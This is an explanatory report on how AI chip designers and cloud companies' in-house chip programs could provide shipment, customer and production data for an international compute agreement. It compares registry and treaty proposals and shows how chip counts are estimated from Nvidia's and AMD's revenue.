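# AI Chip Designers and Cloud Companies' In-House Chip Programs as Sources of Shipment and Customer Data for an International Compute Agreement

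## How an AI chip is made and what its designer knows

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip package built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for video games) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Companies need very large numbers of accelerators to train and run the most capable models, so several proposals for international control of AI focus on the chips. A compute agreement would be an accord between states to limit or monitor this hardware. Its parties would need to know how many accelerators exist, how powerful they are, where they are and who holds them.

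Outsiders can already answer some of this, though they can count chips better than they can locate them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into finding existing chips, following new chips into monitored facilities, and checking what the monitored chips do. For existing chips, it uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. The large data centres that Epoch AI had catalogued housed only 15% of the stock. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million were in the Chinese total, and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

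The companies that design the chips are an obvious source of better figures, since there are few of them and each orders and sells its own product. An agreement could impose a reporting duty, which requires a company to state how many chips it handled and who received them, or a cap, which sets a binding upper limit on that number. A cap works only on a company that controls the number being limited. A designer controls its own orders and sales, but not a factory's output.

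### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories, so other companies make them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the main suppliers at each stage, which makes one of its accelerators a convenient example to follow through production.

Nvidia has a chip's full specification from the design stage, including the speed and memory that would determine whether an agreement covers the chip. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. The foundry prints many copies of the processor onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, and each copy, once cut out, is called a die. The foundry's records show how many wafers it processed for each customer, and Nvidia has the matching purchase orders. Neither set of records gives the number of accelerators, because some dies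 on every wafer fail. Calculating that number also requires the yield, the share of dies that work.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied concentration along the AI supply chain and found that three firms supply essentially all of this memory. Nvidia itself buys from all three, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so its memory invoices could serve as a rough check on its chip figures. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, carries 80 gigabytes and the later H200 carries 141, so a given quantity of memory limits how many accelerators could have been made with it. Stockpiled memory would make the check less precise.

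Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one working unit. TSMC performs close to 90% of it, by Akimitsu's estimate, using a process called CoWoS. This is the first point in the chain where anyone can count whole accelerators. Contract manufacturers then take over, and Nvidia lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for the assembly, testing and packaging of its final products. Tests show which units work, and a manufacturer can tie each result to a serial number.

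Most accelerators then go into servers, which Nvidia usually does not build. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling the rest. The server maker is the company that can say which chips went into each machine and who bought it.

A chip's designer may not know who ended up with it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, map the routes by which Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server makers, and others from resellers. The resellers are often small firms scattered around the world, and they get their stock from a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. When a customer buys from a reseller, the reseller holds the invoice that names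 the final customer, and it is three or four companies away from Nvidia.

Only the data-centre operator has direct records of what is in the building, in the form of intake papers, rack-level inventories and equipment databases. US export recordkeeping rules do not generally require anyone to keep such inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald note that operators the US government has approved as "Data Center Validated End Users" are an exception and must keep the logs and report twice a year.

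### Merchant designers and in-house programs

Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, are merchant designers, which means they sell their chips to other companies. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta run in-house programs, which design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. People in the industry call these accelerators custom chips, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits).

In-house chips make up too large a share of AI computing power to leave out. Epoch AI estimates in *Who owns the world's compute?* that Google holds around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, more than anyone else, and that around three quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs. The other big cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out chips from Microsoft's and Meta's own programs, which make far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

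The two kinds of designer have nearly opposite gaps in their records. A merchant designer has an invoice for every sale and publishes revenue that outsiders can turn into rough chip counts, but it loses track of each chip when the buyer takes delivery. An in-house program may sell no chips, in which case it has no customer invoices and often no separate revenue line, but the company knows which of its own buildings each chip went to. The distinction is starting to weaken, since Epoch AI expected Google to begin selling TPUs to outside customers in 2026.

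In-house programs often use a design partner, which turns the customer's plan for a chip into a layout that a foundry can manufacture and may also place the orders. Broadcom does both for Google's TPU, so Google in effect buys its own chip from Broadcom. Amazon does more of the work itself, having acquired the chip designer Annapurna Labs, though Epoch AI reports that it still works with the design firms Marvell and Alchip. A rule that requires "the designer" to report would have to specify whether it means the customer or the design partner, because the company whose name is on the chip may not have the foundry's receipts.

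### Units of count

Companies and analysts count chips in several units, so the same shipment can look small or large depending on the unit. The smallest unit in common use is the die. A package is the finished accelerator and may hold one or more processor dies. A server holds several packages, and a rack holds many servers.

Other units measure computing power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts chip counts to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so a chip's TPP is roughly the same across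 number formats.

Nvidia's specifications list 72 Blackwell GPUs in each GB200 NVL72 rack, so a shipment of 1,000 racks contains 72,000 GPUs. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025) datasheet lists four GPUs in each compute tray, the part of the rack that corresponds to a server. Each Blackwell package contains two processor dies. At 8-bit precision, a rack performs 360 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), or 5 petaflops per GPU. An H100 performs 1.979 petaflops, so each GPU in the rack equals about 2.53 H100s by this measure. The Blackwell GPU's TPP, which is teraflops multiplied by bit length, is 5,000 × 8 = 40,000.

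| Unit | Total for the same shipment |
|---|---|
| Racks | 1,000 |
| Servers (compute trays) | 18,000 |
| Packages | 72,000 |
| Dies | 144,000 |
| H100-equivalents | about 182,000 |
| TPP | 2.88 billion |

A company could truthfully report any of these numbers, and there has already been public confusion between dies and packages. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped. Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies, so his figure equals 3 million packages.

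Nvidia's headline speed for the rack is 720 petaflops, double the ordinary 360, because it assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its data. Anyone who divided the headline figure by the H100's speed without sparsity would count the shipment as about 364,000 H100-equivalents, twice the correct number.

Counting packages is simple and hard to dispute, but it treats very different products alike. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equal about 2.3 million H100s, while a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal only about 670,000. Measures of computing power account for this difference, but they rely on theoretical peak speeds, and Epoch AI itself calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy for real performance. It is probably best to request the number of packages of each model, because the other units can be calculated from those counts and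 the chips' specifications, but the counts can't be recovered from a single total in TPP.

The total also depends on the stage at which chips are counted. Chips are packaged, then delivered, then put into operation in a data centre, so accurate counts of each stage on the same day will differ. Epoch AI tries to count chips at delivery.

### The designer's records

A merchant designer such as Nvidia would normally hold the following:

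- Purchase orders to the foundry, the memory makers and the contract manufacturers. These run ahead of production. Nvidia sometimes places orders that it cannot cancel well before its usual lead times, so an order is evidence of a future chip.
- Serial numbers, and for recent chips something better. Advanced AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key, which lets a chip that is switched on prove its identity.
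- Customers' purchase orders and invoices, with the buyer's name, the quantity and the price.
- Shipping papers, such as bills of lading and carriers' tracking data, which give the first delivery address. For exports from the United States, the exporter must also file the shipment's details with the government in advance. If a server maker does the exporting, the filing is the server maker's.
- Warranty and support registrations. Nvidia's support records identify the account, the product and, where applicable, the serial number.
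- Software registrations, for customers who choose to enrol.

The last two come closest to showing where a chip is now, but both leave large gaps. Customers can buy support from Nvidia, a reseller or a server maker. Nvidia's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide* sets local support hours by where the product is deployed, so a support contract can reveal a location. But customers don't have to buy support. It is also non-transferable, and Nvidia may end it when the product passes to a new owner, who then has little reason to contact Nvidia.

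On the software side, Nvidia now offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence. An owner installs a small program on its machines, and the service displays the owner's GPUs site by site. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also check cryptographically that each GPU is genuine. If everyone used the service, it would provide something very close to the inventory that an agreement needs. But when Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that the service was opt-in and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology.

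A merchant designer normally doesn't know what happens to its chips after the first sale unless someone tells it. Nvidia can only estimate where its indirect customers are based. Much of its revenue comes from companies with headquarters in Taiwan, many of which build servers for somebody else. Nvidia's *Segment Information* estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from these companies in fiscal year 2026. The estimate is useful to an investor but less so to a registry, because it gives a share of revenue and not the number of chips or their addresses.

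The law does little to make designers find out more. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under US export rules, Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what a distributor or reseller does with the chips only if they know that it intends to divert them. They must ask questions when a deal shows warning signs and may not deliberately avoid the answers, but they have no general duty to track each chip to its final owner.

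Even a complete list of serial numbers would need checking against the hardware. Prosecutors in a 2026 US case allege that three men affiliated with Supermicro conspired to smuggle servers to China, and that the scheme included fooling inspectors with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Inspectors who checked only the stickers would have missed the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend screening by serial number first, then having a powered-on chip confirm its identity with its key.

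Sales records also don't show whether a chip is still in use. Cumulative sales totals include chips that have since broken, gone into storage or changed hands. And when a cloud company rents out a chip it owns, both the company and its customer could be said to hold the chip, but a merchant designer's invoice can identify only the company.

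## What treaty and registry proposals ask of chip designers

Researchers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. In the simpler proposals, companies would report what they make and sell. In the more ambitious ones, inspectors would visit the factories, and chip designers would have a smaller role.

### Reports from designers and sellers

The most modest proposal, in Cheng's (2024) *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, needs no treaty. The report, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, considers a registry that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, could require. Chip companies would register high-end AI chips at manufacture, and owners would report each transfer to a new owner. Cheng left out special hardware in the chips, judging it difficult to build and probably possible to bypass.

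Cheng expected the registration duty to be easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market for chips offered for sale, so the agency could work with only two or three companies. That share left out most other designers, which kept their chips and sold cloud access to them. Covering only two or three companies would leave a large gap today, since Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs alone supply nearly a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

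Transfer reports would be harder to get. American arms regulations already require US companies to report certain transfers, but Cheng found no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them. The US could try to impose this requirement by expanding its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused would risk losing access to American supply chains, including future AI chips. Cheng expected US allies to object to this much American surveillance. Yet reports of sales between foreign companies matter most for finding out who holds the chips, because resellers abroad often make the final sale.

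Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an international Secure Chips Agreement. It borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members allow nuclear exports only to countries that accept safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that follow agreed safeguards on AI development.

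In the agreement's first phase, chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry. The registry would track chips from fabrication to data centre to destruction, and each chip could carry a unique ID. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

This list adds a foundry and the in-house programs that Cheng set aside, but it omits AMD, design partners such as Broadcom, and all server makers and resellers. A registry with only these six members would record Nvidia's first sales and the chips the cloud companies hold, but it would not show where chips went after Nvidia sold them to server makers.

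The second phase would address this by adding a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If someone diverted a chip, its last recorded holder would be held responsible. This would give Nvidia and every later seller a reason to check every buyer, which US law does not require them to do.

Inspectors would also audit the registry at random. Belfield argues that they needn't check every chip, because a data centre for frontier AI needs so many that a sample would probably reveal their diversion. For example, if 1% of the chips in the registry are not at their listed locations, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. But the sample can't include chips that nobody reported, because the auditor draws it from the registry.

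A third proposal would cover production as well as sales. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting AI training above a set amount of computation. The system includes a global compute supply registry, for which chip manufacturers, fabrication plants ("fabs") and semiconductor suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records to an international body.

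The proposal doesn't say how designers and factories would divide the reporting, or whether "manufacturer" includes a company like Nvidia. Presumably Nvidia would supply the specifications and sales, and TSMC the production volumes. Before either could report, a group of governments and technical agencies would have to define which chips count. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest basing that definition on standard performance tests such as MLPerf.

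Governments would use the registry to refuse export licences to companies with suspicious figures, or to investigate their customers, but the registry itself would not block any sale. Inspectors would carry out regular and surprise audits, comparing the entries with the fabs' output logs, customs and shipping papers, and large buyers' purchase and deployment data. If Nvidia wanted to hide 50,000 chips, it would need false records at the fab and the buyer to match its own. An in-house program is harder to check this way because the designer and the buyer are the same company.

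### Monitoring that starts at the factory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities.

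Under the draft, monitoring of new chips would begin at fabrication and continue until they are installed in a declared facility. It would cover the production of high-bandwidth memory and processor dies, then testing, packaging and assembly. The notes to the draft suggest these steps as a starting point, along with key inputs such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A plant that the coalition could not track would have to stop producing AI chips.

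The draft treaty covers chip designers mainly as sellers, since it does not list chip design itself. The coalition's technical body must authorise any sale or transfer before a member country may allow it. The body would normally approve sales within and between member countries, but not sales to anyone else. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of every planned transfer of AI chips, even a domestic one, and would probably have to get much of the information from Nvidia and other sellers.

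The draft relies on owners and governments for data on existing chips. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and be updated at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues list distributors' sales records as one of several tools for finding the clusters. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction, whereas cumulative sales totals keep counting chips after they are destroyed.

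An earlier MIRI report treats these measures as separate building blocks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe four that bear on counting chips:

- Owners and data-centre operators register which chips they have and where, and update the entry after a sale.
- Companies in the supply chain register their production facilities.
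- Those companies document each transfer and storage of components, which creates a chain of custody.
- Inspectors visit fabs and monitor them continuously, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They check that a plant has the capacity it declared and isn't making or distributing chips without permission.

Scher and Thiergart rate the ownership registry and the fab inspections as highly feasible within a year, but they assume very strong political support and say they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

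Designers would be one link in the chain of custody and might also have to open their designs to foreign experts. If an agreement required special hardware in each chip, such as a location-reporting mechanism, inspectors would need to examine the design and then test randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory had followed it, a kind of check that has no equivalent for sales reports.

### Tracking, registries and caps in eight proposals

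Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. These include the proposals just described from Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, but not Cheng's or Belfield's. Another is Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips. The other four are from Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre, Wasil and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues.

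| Proposal | Production tracking | Location registry | Production caps | Fab inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miotti and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Aguirre | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
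| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Seven of the eight proposals include a location registry and six include production tracking, but only two would cap production. A "No" is weak evidence that a proposal excludes a measure. For example, the MIRI draft would monitor chip factories but leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written, which may be why it is marked "No" for fab inspections. The categories also don't specify who would report, so a foundry's logs and a designer's order book could both count as production tracking.

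The MIRI draft would let the coalition's governing council limit total annual production of AI chips, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement. Such a limit would be hard to enforce through designers. If Nvidia agreed to halve its orders, TSMC could give the spare capacity to AMD, or to Broadcom for Google's TPUs, and the world might end up with just as much computing power.

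To cap total output through designers, the parties would have to give each designer a share of the limit and renegotiate the shares whenever another company started designing chips. A limit on the output of the foundries or packaging plants would apply to all designers at once. Designers are better placed to enforce a cap on sales to a particular country, because they can refuse an order, although they would still need resellers to do the same.

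### Asking designers or counting at factories

Designers are a good place to start because they could begin reporting quickly. There are few large ones outside China, most are American, and they already keep the relevant records. The US government could require reports from them without waiting for a treaty. Factory monitoring, by contrast, depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan's disputed status makes it difficult for it to join an agreement with China. Scher and colleagues suggest a way around this based on nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it is not a party to the NPT. A similar arrangement might work for chips, but it would have to be negotiated first.

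Designers also have information that factories lack. TSMC, for example, has no reason to know which cloud company bought the chips it made for Nvidia. An inspector at a factory can count only the chips that leave after the inspection begins. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips are already in use and that apparently nobody has tracked them centrally. Designers' old invoices are one of the few ways to reconstruct where those chips first went.

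Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors at a data centre can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a list of the chips that should be there. A designer's shipment data, with serial numbers, would be a natural starting point for that list.

The main argument for factories is that documents are easy to falsify. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export paperwork as low in effectiveness and on-site inspections as high. They think paperwork checks alone would work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. Under an international agreement, the evader could be a government, and Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Such a government could order a designer in its territory to under-report, and the company's books might then be wrong even though they were internally consistent.

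Building a secret chip factory would be much harder than falsifying an invoice. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and they think tracking critical equipment could probably prevent covert production for years. Monitoring factories would also reveal designers that nobody had listed, because even an unknown start-up has to get its chips made somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking failed completely, governments could still halt production at the few plants involved; there is no similar fallback if a reporting system fails.

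The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The board was writing about AI developers, which report on their own systems under rules in the European Union, the United States and China, but chip designers have similar reasons to give incomplete or misleading reports. Detailed shipment figures can expose customers and strategy to competitors, and admitting that chips were diverted could bring penalties or reduce sales. The board nevertheless accepts self-reporting as a possible first step, because secure verification hardware would take a few years to develop and install widely.

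Baker and colleagues say outside checks have to confirm both that a party's declarations are true and that it has left nothing out. An auditor with access to Nvidia's books can do much of the first job, but the second needs evidence from elsewhere. For new chips, the best available evidence is probably a factory count.

Factory monitoring also relies partly on self-reporting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a hypothetical system for advanced fabs that starts with "accountancy reporting", in which the plant declares its chips and chip-making machines. Inspections for undeclared items and diversion follow, possibly with continuous monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the site. The advantage of factory monitoring is that inspectors can compare the declaration with physical objects on the site.

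Inspectors would have to identify AI chips, which make up less than 1% of all high-end chips by an estimate that Belfield cites. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because current AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But they concede that a chip's function is difficult to judge from the outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a factory gate could weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A gate check would reveal much less about a box of chips, so inspectors would probably need access to the production line or its records.

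Chip companies may resist that access to protect their trade secrets. Belfield notes that American drug companies had the same concern when they lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Reports from designers would be less intrusive, but they would also contain information that companies guard.

The two sources are most useful together. Suppose a packaging plant reports finishing one million Blackwell packages for Nvidia in a year, and Nvidia reports delivering 930,000, adding 50,000 to its own stock and scrapping 5,000. The remaining 15,000 packages are unexplained. They are only 1.5% of production, but at 2.53 H100-equivalents each, they equal about 38,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a data centre of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide it. The missing chips would also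 be enough to fill more than 2,000 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest size that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered.

Some of the gap could have innocent causes, such as packages in transit or two companies closing their books on different days. Investigators would need the shipping papers to rule these out, and then the server makers' and resellers' invoices to look for any packages still unaccounted for.

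## Nvidia and AMD: what their figures say about chips shipped

Nvidia knows how many accelerators it delivers each quarter, but it doesn't regularly publish the number. Outsiders have to estimate it from Nvidia's published revenue. AMD publishes less detail, so estimates of its shipments are rougher.

### What Nvidia publishes

The most useful figure is revenue from Nvidia's data-centre business, which sells all of its mainstream AI accelerators. For years Nvidia divided this revenue into compute, which is mainly GPUs and accompanying processors plus small amounts of software and cloud rental, and networking, which covers the switches, cables and other parts that connect chips to each other. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported $193.7 billion of data-centre revenue, including $162.4 billion from compute.

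Nvidia doesn't consistently break compute revenue down by chip model, but its executives give some of the missing figures on calls with analysts. For example, they said Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025.

Nvidia and AMD also sometimes mention numbers of chips, but seldom in a form that can be added up. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, or about 72,000 GPUs. This is a rate at one moment, not a total. On its August 2026 earnings call, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028. These are planned deployments, so they can't be counted as chips shipped.

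### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments by splitting each quarter's compute revenue among chip models, using the executives' remarks, and then dividing each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

A simplified version of this calculation starts with the $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for August to October 2025. BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of the call with analysts, puts networking at $8.2 billion, which leaves $43.0 billion for compute. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware. At 97%, hardware revenue is $41.7 billion.

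According to the same summary, about $2 billion of the revenue came from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The GB300, an upgraded Blackwell with more memory, accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. If everything except Hopper was Blackwell, the GB300 brought in about $26.5 billion and the older GB200 about $13.2 billion. The table divides these amounts by the geometric mean of the low and high ends of Epoch AI's price range for each chip.

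| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Middle price | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 | 78,000 |
| GB200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 355,000 |
| GB300 | $26.5 billion | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 | 613,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | | 1,046,000 |

The price is the least reliable input to this estimate. Nvidia would have sold about 860,000 Blackwells in the quarter if prices were at the top of both Blackwell price ranges, and about 1.1 million if they were at the bottom.

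Nvidia has no public price list for these chips. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a list price may have been a 2020 server with eight A100 GPUs, which cost $199,000. Analysts estimate that a full GB200 rack costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU is lower because part of the rack's price counts as networking and, when another company assembles the rack, some of the money for ordinary components doesn't go to Nvidia. Epoch AI concluded that $35,000 to $40,000 was about right, then widened the range by $2,000 at each end, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

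Errors in how revenue is split between models affect the estimated total less when the models have similar prices. If the GB300 had brought in half of Blackwell revenue instead of two-thirds, the estimated number of Blackwells would rise by only 2 or 3%, but the number of GB300s would fall by a quarter. The total changes more when one model is much cheaper. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, sold for about $11,400 in 2025. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the GB300 to the H20 would remove 23,000 GB300s from the estimate and add 88,000 H20s.

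Epoch AI also counts the H200 together with the H100, and the B100 with the B200, because Nvidia never published separate figures. It rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU, down to zero. An agreement that set different rules for the H200 and the H100, for example because the H200 has more memory, couldn't use these estimates to apply them.

For most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's database, the upper bound is roughly twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in those for any other designer, partly because it could check them against a count from Nvidia.

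### Nvidia's own count as a test

In late 2025, Jensen Huang said how many GPUs of each generation Nvidia had shipped through October, excluding China. After a correction to his Blackwell figure, the comparison with Epoch AI's model looks like this:

| | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
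| All chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| H100-equivalents | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The last row counts each Hopper as one H100 and each Blackwell as 2.53.

The 2% error for all chips understates the method's inaccuracy, because the model had too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Blackwells are much faster, so the model underestimated total computing power by around 860,000 H100-equivalents, enough for many large data centres.

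The Hopper result is also a weak test, because Epoch AI had already used Huang's statement to set its prices, which made some of the agreement inevitable. Huang said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's own breakdown of compute revenue attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, which at $25,000 each would mean about 5 million chips. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that Huang would round 5 million down to 4 million, so it raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025.

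The 15% error for Blackwell is probably a better guide to how far off the method can be. The true error may be a little larger, because the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up.

Epoch AI says the gap may exist because it assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, or because its Blackwell prices are too high, perhaps because Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumed. If the revenue split is right, the average Blackwell sold for about $33,000, not the $39,000 implied by the model. Epoch AI decided not to investigate further, but Nvidia could resolve the question from its sales records.

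Correcting Huang's Blackwell figure from 6 million dies to 3 million packages halves it. His slide gave his counting rule only in small print: "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". By that rule, an NVL72 rack contains 144 GPUs, not 72.

A reader who missed the small print would have overstated shipments by 3 million packages, or about 7.6 million H100-equivalents, which is far more than any error in Epoch AI's model. In this case, the reader could catch the mistake by checking revenue. The model implies about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue through October 2025, which would be less than $17,000 each for 6 million GPUs, but Huang had said in March 2024 that a Blackwell would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

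A check like this works for a total that covers several quarters of known revenue, but it is harder to apply to a forward-looking figure such as the 2 million GPUs for Amazon. If Nvidia was counting dies, Amazon will receive only 1 million packages. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, also has two dies per package, so the ambiguity will continue after Blackwell.

### Nvidia's latest quarters

Huang's count is now a year old and covers less than half of Nvidia's sales since February 2022. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $309 billion from then to October 2025, and about $334 billion in the following four quarters. Epoch AI's test therefore provides little evidence about most of the chips that Nvidia has sold since 2022, particularly as prices and products have changed.

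Nvidia also changed its revenue categories in its results for the quarter to April 2026, replacing compute and networking with "Hyperscale" and "ACIE". "Hyperscale" is revenue from public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" is revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. Nvidia has recalculated its quarterly table back to fiscal year 2025 on this basis. The table lists no chip models or quantities, and the new categories sort revenue by type of customer, so they are of little help in counting chips.

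The April-quarter release also kept the old split, with $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. Nvidia's August 2026 release gave $89.0 billion for the data-centre business without that split. For the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, divides this into $60.1 billion for hyperscale and $47.5 billion for the rest.

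Anyone who starts from the $107.6 billion alone has to guess how much of it was networking. Networking's share rose from 16% in the quarter to October 2025 to 20% in the quarter to April 2026. Compute revenue in the latest quarter was about $86 billion if that share stayed at 20%, or about $81 billion if it rose to 25%. At the GB300's middle price, the difference equals roughly 125,000 GPUs, and uncertainty about prices widens the range further.

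The latest quarter was also the first with large sales of Vera Rubin, the platform that succeeds Blackwell. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Rubin revenue at $20 billion. A revenue figure for a single generation is helpful, but Rubin prices have not been tested as Hopper and Blackwell prices were. At a hypothetical $50,000 per GPU, $20 billion would mean 400,000 GPUs, and at $80,000, 250,000. If the figure covers whole racks, it also includes sales of other processors and networking equipment.

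Nvidia is also selling a wider range of data-centre products. In August it announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for running AI models that is a separate product line from its GPUs. It also said that SpaceXAI would deploy Nvidia's Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any server. An estimate that divides all compute revenue by GPU prices would count revenue from stand-alone CPUs as GPU revenue, and so overstate the number of GPUs sold. These CPU sales may still be small compared with GPU sales, but the same problem is already the main one in estimates for AMD.

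### AMD's mixed segment

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI accelerators and EPYC server CPUs in a single data-centre segment, and usually doesn't say how much came from each. Outsiders therefore have to estimate Instinct revenue before they can follow the steps Epoch AI uses for Nvidia.

Epoch AI relied mainly on AMD's statements that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from its MI300 accelerators passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter of that year. It divided the $5 billion among the four quarters to be consistent with the second-quarter figure. For 2025 it had no annual total and relied on AMD's remarks about demand. It estimates that Instinct's share of data-centre revenue fell from about half at the end of 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025, when US export controls blocked one chip and another sold poorly. The share then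 recovered when AMD introduced the MI350 series. Because the share varies so much, one quarter's share is not a reliable estimate of the next quarter's.

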